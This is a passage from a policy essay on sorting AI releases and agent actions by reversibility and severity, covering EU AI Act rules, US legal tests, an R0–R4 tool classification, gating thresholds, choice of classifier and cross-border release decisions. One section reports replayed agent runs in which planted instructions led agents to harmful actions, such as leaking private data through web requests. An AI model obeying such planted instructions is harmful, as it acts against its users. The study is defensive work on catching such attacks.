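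Irreversibility matters more in the rules on reporting accidents. Providers of high-risk systems must report "serious incidents", and Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the definition in Article 3(49) as it stood in July 2026. A death counts, and so does serious harm to health, property or the environment, even if it can be repaired. A disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible".

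Suppose an AI system cuts off a city's water for three days. If engineers restore the supply and nobody is hurt, the provider may not have to report the failure under this heading. Officials could then miss a warning about a fault that might do permanent damage next time. Irreversibility is a reasonable test for deciding who needs permission, but a poor one for deciding which failures should be reported to officials, because recoverable failures are the least harmful ones to learn from.

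The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to recognise an irreversible disruption. Its examples include patient records that nobody can reliably restore and a power substation that would take years to replace. The guidance treats damage as irreversible when repair would be slow and difficult, even if it is possible.

Providers have two days to report an irreversible disruption, compared with 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. If a provider can't yet tell whether the disruption is irreversible, under the draft it should still file an initial report. That is sensible, because an unnecessary report takes little work and officials can close the file.

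The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives irreversibility a smaller role. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers of the most capable models must look for risks beyond the code's fixed list, and the factors they consider include how quickly the damage could happen and whether it would be difficult or impossible to reverse. These requirements do not oblige a developer to get permission before causing an irreversible risk.

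Another law firm, BCLP, reports that the code repeats the two-day deadline for irreversible disruption of infrastructure and allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A theft of model weights would presumably fall under the longer deadline, even though engineers can eventually rebuild a substation and nobody can get back every copy of a stolen model.

The AI Act comes closest to sorting by reversibility in Article 60, which requires that people be able to reverse the results of real-world tests. These tests can go ahead if the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, unless national law has no procedure for tacit approval.

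### Two American tests

The US Endangered Species Act requires a federal agency to consult government wildlife specialists before it does anything that may harm a protected species. Under section 7(d), which Congress added in 1978, the agency may continue other work during the consultation but may not make any "irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that would rule out reasonable alternatives.

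Courts have had to decide which acts count as irreversible. After the government listed the Snake River chinook salmon as threatened, environmentalists sued the Forest Service for failing to consult on its plans for two national forests. In *Pacific Rivers Council v. Thomas* (1994), a federal appeals court ruled that the Forest Service had to consult even though it had already adopted the plans. The court also held that timber sales are irreversible commitments in themselves and couldn't go ahead during the consultation. Because it classified timber sales as a category, the judges didn't have to examine each one.

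A similar rule could make a permit system for model weights less burdensome. While the agency reviewed a model, the developer could keep testing it and offer a hosted version to selected customers, but it couldn't publish the weights or sign a contract promising to publish them by a certain date.

The courts' test of irreparable harm works less well for this purpose. When deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a judge weighs irreparable harm along with who will probably win the case, how an injunction would affect each side, and the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to limit the US Navy's sonar training off southern California because it might injure whales. The lower courts had applied a standard under which a possibility of irreparable harm could be enough, but the Supreme Court held that the harm must be likely.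 It also lifted the limits the Navy had challenged, because the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any irreparable harm to the whales.

Weighing harms on both sides is reasonable, but requiring the harms to be likely would be a serious problem for model weights. A 5% chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic doesn't make that outcome likely, so a judge who applied this standard might well allow the release. If Congress wanted an agency to go to court to block publication, the law would need to set a lower standard of proof.

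### The Systemic Irreversibility Baseline

The tracks proposed in *Beyond Remediation* depend on a threshold that the preprint calls the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. A harm crosses it by meeting three conditions:

- Nobody can restore the affected system to working as well as it did before, within a period that is useful to governments.
- The harm damages trust, credibility or the standing of institutions across many decisions.
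- It spreads through networks faster than anyone can contain or correct it.

Suppose an AI system invents a story that a plumber robs his customers. If the only reader accepts a correction and the plumber gets his job back, ordinary remedies are enough. If his neighbours keep believing the story and he has to leave town, the harm is irreversible but local, so strict liability applies. If AI systems spread thousands of such stories about election officials, faster than anyone can correct them, the harm may cross the Baseline. If the plumber instead loses work because a machine repairs pipes better than he does, economic policy should deal with the loss.

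Developers of systems that could cross the Baseline would have to provide human oversight and record where content came from. They would also have to refer decisions to a person when the system is too uncertain, and make users slow down and think before relying on an answer.

This scheme fits misinformation much better than physical harm. If a published model helps someone start an epidemic, the deaths are irreversible and the disease spreads quickly. But the second condition concerns trust and institutions, so the epidemic would cross the Baseline only if it also damaged those. Otherwise it might fall under strict liability, although no developer could pay for the damage. A regulator that wanted to use the scheme for biological risks would have to drop the second condition or treat physical harm separately.

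The Baseline also sorts harms, but a regulator has to decide about acts. When a company launches a chatbot, nobody knows whether its next false story will reach one person or a million. Officials could classify the chatbot by the worst harm it might plausibly do, but they would have to agree on what is plausible. The preprint relies on existing research and a comparison of laws, so it is still unclear whether two officials using the scheme would put the same product on the same track.

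### Five classes for an agent's actions

It is easier to classify a single action than a whole product. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the tools that AI agents use, such as commands to edit a file or send a message, into five classes:

- R0 actions change nothing. The agent may take them on its own.
- R1 actions are exactly restorable. The agent may take them and then tell the user.
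- R2 actions are compensable, meaning that a known further step puts things right at a limited cost, such as a cancellation fee. The agent must ask first or stay within a budget that the user has approved.
- R3 actions are hard to recover from, for example because another person has to help. The agent must ask every time.
- R4 actions are irreversible. The agent may never take them on its own, though a person can authorise one.

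An action belongs in R1 only if somebody has a full record of the earlier state, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Editing a private file can meet these conditions, but posting on a public page can't, because outsiders may read the message before anyone deletes it. The classifier puts any tool it doesn't recognise in R4 unless trusted labels from the tool's maker support a lower class.

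Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with help from AI, putting 62% of the tools in R0 and 21% in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested. Of the 148 tools rated, 75 kept their draft class, 67 moved to a stricter one and six moved to a more lenient one. The draft and the review differed most on R1, the restorable class. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft had put there, and Sufi confirmed only one of them.

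A co-author who approves an AI system's suggestions isn't an independent check, and some of the differences came from unclear definitions. But the pattern suggests that "restorable" is the easiest class to assign too readily.

Toolmakers already give many tools simple labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi compared the classes implied by those labels with their own classes for 481 tools and found that 118 differed. In 61 of those cases, the difference changed whether an agent would have to ask permission. An agent following the makers' labels would have skipped 20 approvals that the new classes required and asked for 41 that they didn't. The comparison can't show which classification was right, because the new classes were only drafts.

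The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from early 2025. Some runs included planted instructions meant to make the agent do something harmful. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. Their system would have paused the agent before all 29, while a simpler rule requiring permission before every change would have caught 18. The system would have caught the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. An agent that has read private data can send it out in a web request.

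In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the new system would have asked permission 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. Both rules interrupt people often. Under the new system, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a request. Someone who gets that many requests may start approving them unread, which the replay couldn't measure.

The most useful part of the work tests whether undoing an action restores what people care about. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake, but it also erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. Software that merged the changes kept the colleague's paragraph. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

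In a similar case, an agent created a database table, somebody else added a row to it, and the undo command deleted both. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only the states before and after would have passed.

The draft had also classed a command for saving code changes as R1. Its documented undo restored the files, but when used during a merge of two versions, it lost the record that the merge was under way. Closing a browser tab did not fit a single class. In the tested versions, reopening the tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered an unsaved draft from a rich-text editor.

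Waghmare and Sufi ran these tests on artificial examples chosen to probe particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in practice. But a single failure is enough to refute a claim that an action is always reversible.

### A sorting procedure

The legal tests and the two schemes suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. Name the act precisely. "Using an AI agent" is too vague to classify, but "letting an agent pay invoices from approved suppliers" isn't.
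2. Ask who could undo the act and how fast. That person must already have the authority and the tools to do it.
3. Ask how far harm could spread before they did. A fault that takes an hour to repair but a month to notice has a month to spread.
4. Require a demonstration of the reversal in realistic conditions. A company that relies on backups should restore one while its staff are entering new orders. Until it has succeeded, officials should treat the act as irreversible.
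5. Reclassify the act when the facts change, for example when an agent gets new powers or so many people depend on a service that switching it off would hurt them.

These steps establish how reversible an act is. Officials also have to judge how severe its harm could be, or they would require permits for systems that could do little harm, such as limerick generators. The table applies the procedure to six acts.

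| Act | Who could undo it, and how fast | How far harm could spread first | What the company must demonstrate | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a hosted chatbot for homework help | The provider can change it or switch it off within hours | Many pupils get wrong answers, which teachers can mostly correct | A timed shutdown and a return to an earlier version | Release and correct afterwards |
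| Offering a hosted medical adviser | The provider can switch it off, but nobody can undo a death | Every patient who follows bad advice before someone notices | A timed shutdown and a way to trace injuries to advice | Supervised trial in which doctors check the advice |
| Letting an agent edit a shop's customer records | The shop's staff, within hours, if they have a backup | Orders and emails based on wrong records | A restored backup that keeps later changes | Let the agent act alone after a successful test, and ask a person until then |
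| Letting an agent make payments | The bank or the recipient, sometimes, within days | Up to the whole balance within minutes | Working spending limits and a way to freeze the account | Let the agent act alone within a budget, and ask a person above it |
| Publishing the weights of a weak model | Nobody | Worldwide, but the model adds little to what people can already do | Test results showing that it is weak, since no reversal is possible | Publish without a permit |
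| Publishing the weights of a strong model that could help with a virus attack | Nobody | Worldwide, possibly before anyone notices | Test results and evidence that the release is safe enough, since no reversal is possible | Prior approval |

The payment agent's budget has to cover its total spending. If the limit applied only to each payment, a fraudster could trick the agent into sending £50 a hundred times, and it would lose £5,000 without asking for approval. The same budget should cover every copy of the agent that can draw on the account.

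An AI medical adviser needs more than a tested off switch, because its provider can't undo a death caused by bad advice. Doctors would have to check the advice before patients act on it, at least until there is good evidence that the adviser is safe.

The two releases of weights are equally irreversible, and they are treated differently only because one model could do much more damage. Reclassifying a published model won't retrieve it, so before the release testers should allow for improvements that other people might make afterward. Reclassification is still useful for relaxing requirements. If ten comparable models become public while an application is pending, the permit may no longer be worth the delay.

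### How sure officials need to be

Officials will often be unsure where an act belongs. Let *q* be the chance that it is both irreversible and severe, *L* the loss if they let such an act through, and *C* the cost of gating a harmless act, which means making it wait for approval. Suppose for now that the gate prevents the whole loss. Gating then saves *qL* on average and wastes (1 − *q*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

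*q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 99, the threshold is 1%. At a *q* of 2%, officials who gate 1,000 such acts would hold up 980 harmless ones, at a total cost of 980, and prevent 20 disasters that would have cost a total of 1,980. So they should gate all 1,000, even though nearly all are harmless.

Real gates are less effective. Testers may overlook a danger, or a foreign developer may publish a similar model soon afterwards. If the gate prevents only a quarter of the loss, *L*/4 replaces *L* in the formula, and the threshold rises to 1/25.75, or about 3.9%. The same 1,000 acts would still cost 980 to gate, but the saving would fall to 495, so officials should let them go ahead. An agency with better tests can therefore justify reviewing more acts.

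The formula offers only two choices, gating or not gating. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) adds a third, which is to wait and monitor. It uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, to compare the expected harm of wrongly blocking an innovation with that of wrongly allowing it. If wrongly blocking it would do far less harm, regulators should block it at once. If wrongly blocking it would do far more, they should allow it at once. Between these extremes, they should wait and monitor.

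The simple formula matches a special case of Kaivanto's model, in which the available science can't distinguish dangerous from safe innovations at all. Regulators can then only compare average costs, and the middle range, where waiting and monitoring makes sense, disappears. If a test could tell the two apart, regulators would usually do better to run it before deciding. Kaivanto argues that sandboxes help by limiting a trial's length and scale, which keeps the possible costs in the middle range.

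The formula also needs an estimate of *q*, and there may not be a good one. If one expert puts the chance at 0.1% and another at 5%, they would reach opposite conclusions under a 1% threshold, and averaging their estimates would hide the disagreement without resolving it. Officials could instead ask how low *q* would have to be for the release to be acceptable, and whether any evidence supports a figure that low. Such evidence is very hard to get for catastrophes. If *L* is 10,000, the threshold is about 0.01%, and it is difficult to imagine a test that could show the chance to be smaller.

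Adding up harms also ignores who suffers them. The people who wait for a useful model may not be the ones who would die if it helped an attacker, and the formula lets a large enough benefit to the first group outweigh the deaths. Some people refuse that trade because they hold what Kaivanto calls "protected values", which they won't give up for any amount of something else. Someone who thinks no benefit can justify a risk of mass death will reject any value of *C*, and someone who thinks the state must never license publication will reject any value of *L*.

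## Who would classify the risks

Two officials can put different numbers into the same formula, so it matters whose estimates count. The table is a rough comparison of six possible classifiers.

| Classifier | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best, but may know little about attackers or patients | Poor, because a strict class costs it money | Immediate | Fines or lawsuits, if somebody finds the mistake |
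| Sector regulator, such as a medicines agency | Good within its own field | Fair, though it works closely with companies | Weeks or months | Usually publishes its reasons and allows appeals |
| Security agency | Has secret intelligence about attackers | Independent of developers, but may want to use the models itself | Days or weeks, if it has enough testers | Mostly hidden from the public |
| Outside auditor | Good, if the developer gives it full access | Poor if the developer can replace it | Weeks | Can lose its licence or its clients |
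| Court | Depends on experts hired by each side | Strong | Days for an emergency order, otherwise months or years | Written reasons and appeals |
| Legislature | Can't examine each model | Open to lobbying | Years | Elections |

### Developers judging their own systems

The EU's AI Act lets developers make the first judgement of risk. As Ahern explains, it follows the EU's approach to product safety, in which providers show that they meet the rules and mostly don't need a public authority's permission.

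Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of Article 6(3), under which a provider may decide that its own system isn't high-risk even though the Act lists its use, such as recruitment, as high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and its purpose must fit at least one of four descriptions:

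- It does a narrow procedural task, such as putting every CV into the same format.
- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of an interviewer's notes.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, for example to show that a manager has started marking more harshly, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It prepares for an assessment, perhaps by translating application letters.

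A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a tool that predicts how well each applicant would do the job can't use the exception.

Before selling the system, the provider must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. It must share the reasoning with a national authority on request. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration in the 2026 Omnibus, but the final law only shortened it. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers no longer have to summarise their grounds or list the countries where the system is available, but they must still state which of the four conditions they rely on. An official can therefore see that a recruitment tool is registered as doing a narrow procedural task, but has to ask the provider for its reasoning.

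If an authority has sufficient reason to doubt a classification, it must evaluate the system. A provider whose system turns out to be high-risk must comply by a deadline, and can be fined for missing it or for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules. Article 80 provides no fine for an honest mistake that the provider corrects in time. That is fair, but it gives an unsure provider some reason to choose the lighter class and see whether anyone objects.

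People affected by a misclassified system may not know enough to object. Anyone may complain to an authority, and an applicant rejected with the help of a high-risk hiring tool can demand an explanation of the tool's part in the decision. But the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems. If the provider has wrongly decided that its tool isn't high-risk, the employer will probably refuse to explain, and the applicant won't learn what she needs to complain.

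The rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how often providers misuse the exception. Self-classification is reasonable for a CV formatter, because an authority that disagrees can order changes, but it would be a poor choice for publishing a strong model's weights, because nobody could act on the authority's evaluation once the weights were public.

### How often the class is unclear

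Even an honest provider may not know which class its system belongs in. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, tried to classify 106 systems used in departments such as marketing, finance and human resources. It put 19 in the high-risk class and 44 in the low-risk class, and thought one might be prohibited. It couldn't clearly classify the other 42, or about 40%. The high-risk share could therefore be from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had expected 5–15%.

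The uncertainty varied a lot between departments. Nine of the ten human-resources systems were high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. One reason is that the law treats some uses on behalf of the police or other authorities as high-risk. Banks must look for money laundering, and appliedAI couldn't tell whether a bank that uses AI for this is acting on an authority's behalf.

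Another problem was the term "safety component". Suppose an AI system predicts when a lift will need repairs. It isn't part of the lift, but people could be hurt if it misses a worn cable. The Omnibus now excludes systems used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. This excludes a system that shortens the queue for the lift, but people could still argue about the one that predicts repairs.

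The 40% figure is based on drafts of the Act, not the present law. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the classification didn't consider the exception in Article 6(3) and that some cases were unclear for lack of information about the system. The initiative developed its method with partner companies, which had an interest in showing that the rules were vague. It also reported, based on discussions with European institutions, that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk.

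Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, note that classification takes legal, technical and specialist knowledge, and that few researchers have studied how practitioners do it. The European Commission's guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft in May, the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026). These aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a provider that follows them in good faith could still lose in court years later.

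### Assuming danger until tests rule it out

Some AI developers instead treat a model as dangerous if they can't show that it isn't. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy required them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it couldn't rule it out as it had for earlier models, so it added the safeguards and kept studying the question.

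This is a sensible way to handle a small chance of a very large loss. The precaution is also reversible, because a company can remove filters from a hosted model if later tests are reassuring.

Anthropic set the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results itself. A company in that position can also change its threshold when a competitor gets ahead. If its tests miss a danger completely, it will believe it has ruled the danger out.

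A law could adopt the same default by keeping every unclear case in the stricter class until an authority agrees to move it. This would have imposed strict rules on 61 of the 106 systems in appliedAI's sample, many of them ordinary office software. The default therefore makes more sense for irreversible acts that could do severe harm than for everything a company might build.

### A security agency with secret criteria

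Under the American order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The director consults several other officials, including the national cyber director and the White House's head of science policy, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*.

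There is a good case for choosing the NSA. It knows a lot about how foreign governments attack computer networks, and much of that knowledge can't be shared with a civilian regulator's outside experts. The order also relies on a test of what a model can do, which *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease et al., 2026) contrasts with the federal government's earlier computing-power thresholds. A test of ability covers dangerous models even if they fall below such a threshold.

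But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own use for a model that finds unknown flaws. It might designate a model partly to get early access, or be slow to tell a software company about a flaw it wants to exploit. There is no public evidence that it has done either under this order, but because the criteria are classified, outsiders would find it hard to tell.

A developer that disagrees with the director can ask officials to reconsider, but Wilson Sonsini points out that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", so the developer may not know what to dispute. The developer can also refuse to take part, though Levi and colleagues warn that this might make it harder to win government contracts. Cooper and colleagues add that it could face criticism if its model later harmed national security. It would probably have to wait for a binding measure, such as an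 export restriction, before it could go to court.

Commentators disagree about whether the government could make the review compulsory without Congress. Collin Hogue-Spears, an executive at the software company Black Duck, argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that existing national-security laws offer no obvious basis for making developers submit their models. But Wilson Sonsini notes that the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's role in national defence, to demand information from developers. Both may be right, since requiring developers to describe a model is a much smaller demand than requiring them to hand it over.

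The EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, has to give companies more protection. Before it finds that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let it see the file, except for confidential and internal documents. It must then publish the decision, and the Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. A security agency couldn't publish as much, but the government could appoint an independent reviewer with a security clearance to repeat the disputed tests within two weeks, so the developer would at least know that someone outside the NSA had checked the result.

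### Regulators, auditors, courts and legislatures

Sector regulators are a good choice for classifying the risks of products with one main use. A medicines agency, for example, can judge better than the NSA whether an AI medical adviser asks the right questions about chest pain. But it would struggle to judge whether the underlying model can break into a bank's computer systems, so a general-purpose model would need several sector regulators or a body that can draw on their staff.

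Outside auditors could do some of the testing that governments can't staff. The AI Act already requires "notified bodies", which are independent organisations approved by governments, to assess certain high-risk systems. They can see the training data, demand more tests and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. They must give detailed reasons if they refuse a certificate. The provider must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

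Notified bodies check whether a high-risk system follows the rules, not whether a provider was right to call a system low-risk, so a provider that misuses the Article 6(3) exception might never deal with one. If auditors are to help sort risks, somebody has to ask them to check classifications too, perhaps for a random sample of the systems registered under the exception.

An auditor whose client can hire someone else next year has a reason to be lenient. The Omnibus reduces this problem for some high-risk systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission gives the assessment of these systems to a notified body, which works on the Commission's behalf although the provider pays. If the work is poor, the Commission can immediately take the assessment away from that body.

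California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires much less. As signed, it makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but doesn't require them to use any. Disclosure lets customers and journalists ask why a company did all its own testing, but it doesn't give an auditor the power to change the company's classification.

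Courts are too slow to sort every release and hear only the disputes that someone brings, so they are more useful for appeals. A legislature can't assess individual models either, but it can decide which kinds of act need permission and who may update that list. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the list of high-risk uses and the conditions in Article 6(3). The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block a change within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

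The Commission needs "concrete and reliable evidence" to add or remove an exception. That standard is reasonable for hiring tools, but for irreversible acts, the evidence for removing an exception could come only after the harm is done.

### One release, many classifiers

If Utah puts its prescription pilot in the wrong risk class, patients there may suffer, but other states can watch and avoid the mistake. The effects of publishing a model's weights can't be contained within one country. If nine countries refuse permission to publish and a tenth grants it, people in all ten can download the model, so the most permissive country decides for everyone.

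The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. When several people can each take a step alone, the most optimistic of them will usually take it, so the step happens too often even if everyone means well and is right on average.

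Suppose ten independent bodies can each permit a release, and each wrongly approves a dangerous model 5% of the time. The chance that all ten reject it is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one approves it is about 40%, even if none of them is careless or corrupt. With 27 such bodies, one for each EU member state, the chance would be about 75%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be readier to conform to the group's judgement. They could discuss the decision beforehand, or consider what it means that nobody else has acted. A regulator about to approve a model that nine competent regulators have refused should suspect that its own tests missed something. But it might be right, so a fixed rule for combining the regulators' judgements could be better than automatic deference.

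Such a rule also has to limit wrong refusals. Suppose each body wrongly refuses a safe model 30% of the time, because it prefers to be cautious. Four ways of deciding would then have these results:

| Rule | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten bodies can permit release | 40% | Under 0.001% |
| One central body decides | 5% | 30% |
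| Three of ten bodies must approve | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| All ten bodies must approve | Almost zero | 97% |

Requiring three approvals does better than a central body on both counts, while giving every country a veto would block almost everything. But these figures depend on the bodies making independent mistakes. If all ten use the same test and it misses a new way of making a virus, they will all approve the model, and requiring three approvals will add no protection. The bodies would need to design at least some of their tests separately, even though sharing them would be cheaper.

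### Sharing the decision

Mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's approvals, is useful for products that stay under their developer's control. A company with a well-tested scheduling assistant could avoid repeating the same trial in 20 countries. Mutual recognition would change little for model weights, because weights released in one country can already spread to the others. Countries would need to recognise each other's refusals instead, but doing so automatically would give every country a veto over release.

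A shared minimum list would be less ambitious. Countries could agree that nobody may publish a model that gives competent help with making a virus unless several governments have tested it, and keep their own rules for everything else. A short list would be easier to agree on and would limit the damage from wrong refusals. But it would leave out dangers nobody had thought of, so the countries would need a quick way to add to it.

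EU law offers a model for a right of objection. If a provider doesn't correct a misclassified system, a national authority can restrict it in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the other countries must restrict it too. Otherwise, the Commission decides within six months of the notification.

Objections to releasing model weights would have to come before the release. A developer could announce its plans 30 days ahead, and an objection from any participating country could lead to joint testing and put publication on hold until the tests were finished. A mistaken objection would then delay the release by a few weeks rather than prevent it. Objectors should have to give reasons, because otherwise a government could use the procedure to hold back a foreign competitor.

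Under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone now enforces the Act for most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. This prevents a company from benefiting from the most lenient of 27 national authorities. But if the AI Office wrongly decides that a system is harmless, its mistake applies in all 27 countries. A national authority that disagrees can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. If the Office declines, it must explain why, but the national authority can't take over the case.

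That arrangement is tolerable for hosted systems, but four months would be far too long if the disagreement concerned weights that were already public.

Any of these schemes would also have to deal with countries that stay out. If the United States, China and the EU all joined, the scheme would cover most of the developers able to train the strongest models. If one of them refused, its developers could still publish models for everyone to use, and the other members' restrictions would only delay access by the months it took for an equally capable model to appear there.

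## Classifications that proved too lenient

Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and crops have a record of their mistakes, including products that turned out to need much stricter rules than they got. No government has sorted AI releases for long enough to build up such a record.

### Medical devices and the 510(k) route

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, as Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) explain in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*. Class I covers minimal-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, and usually involves no formal testing. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs, and class III covers high-risk ones, such as implanted pacemakers. A class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial and reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most class II devices take an easier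 path, the 510(k) route. The maker has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as its predicate, and laboratory tests are often enough to show this.

In 2011, Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had put in its most serious category. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review by Daniel Kramer and colleagues, reports that 80 of the devices (71%) had come through the 510(k) route. Another eight had been exempt from review.

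Thirteen of the 80 were class III devices, so the FDA had classified them as high-risk but still let their makers use the easier route. Between 2003 and 2007, the agency cleared 228 class III submissions by similarity but approved only about 170 original applications for premarket approval. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the FDA should either move such devices to a lower class or require premarket approval for them.

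The 71% figure doesn't measure the risk of the 510(k) route, because far more devices use it than use premarket approval. Dubin and colleagues counted 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2017, and 310 that it gave premarket approval. If the two routes were equally safe, about 99% of the recalls would involve cleared devices. By the end of 2019, 0.8% of the cleared devices and 5.2% of the approved ones had been recalled in the most serious category.

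That doesn't mean the stricter route makes devices more dangerous, because a pacemaker can kill in ways that a wheelchair can't, and class III devices get more scrutiny after sale, which probably uncovers more faults. To find out whether stricter review prevents recalls, researchers would have to compare similar devices that took different routes. Even premarket trials might have missed some of the faults, because many are small.

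*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes another, more specific weakness of clearance by similarity. Each new device may differ slightly from its predicate, until the latest one uses a different material from the first or goes in a different part of the body. Makers can also use a recalled device as a predicate. This may be harmless if the recall was for a misprinted label, but a design fault could pass to a line of products that nobody has tested in patients.

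### Transvaginal mesh

Both problems affected the mesh that surgeons implanted through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder drop out of place. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* traces pelvic mesh to a sling called ProteGen. ProteGen's predicate was Mersilene, a hernia mesh that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor. The manufacturer recalled ProteGen in 1999, but products cleared with ProteGen as their predicate stayed on sale.

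*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked at the 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. It found that six had no public FDA summary and that the summaries for the other five contained no clinical data. The agency may have seen evidence that it didn't publish, but outside doctors had no way to check.

The FDA cleared the first mesh designed for prolapse in 2001, and about 100 products followed, according to *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery*. Surgeons had good reason to want something new, because between 6% and 29% of women needed another operation after a conventional repair. *Long-Term Outcomes of Restorelle® Direct Fix Anterior Mesh* notes that studies found fewer recurrences with mesh, but also high rates of incontinence, bladder injury and mesh wearing through the vaginal wall.

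The FDA was slow to correct the classification. It issued its first warning in October 2008, after complaints had increased. *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants* reports that the FDA concluded in July 2011 that complications were much more common than expected, and then required manufacturers to study products already on sale. The agency proposed a stricter class in 2014, moved prolapse mesh to class III in 2016, and ordered the remaining products off the market in 2019 because their makers hadn't shown enough long-term benefit over ordinary surgery. This was 18 years after the first clearance and more than ten years after the first warning. Ending sales didn't help women who already had the implants, many of whom needed further operations.

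A regulator that approved model weights because similar ones were already public would be following the logic of the 510(k) route. It could approve a series of small increases in danger, as with the gang that broke into ten more companies after each release. But similarity is a better argument for weights than for mesh, because one more equally capable model may add little risk, while an unsafe mesh endangers each woman who receives it, however many others already have a similar one.

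### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the plane was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

Aircraft makers rate each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be and how much protection the design needs. Conventionally, a major failure should happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) explains that this rating was too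 low to require redundant features, such as a second sensor. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, for a military tanker, used at least two.

The major rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and responding correctly within seconds. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reports that Boeing tested this by moving the tail in a simulator as MCAS would, without simulating the sensor failure that might cause the movement. A faulty sensor would also shake the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so an airline crew would face a more confusing situation than the test pilots did.

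Boeing also had evidence against its assumption. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The committee says Boeing never reported this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, because no rule specifically required it to.

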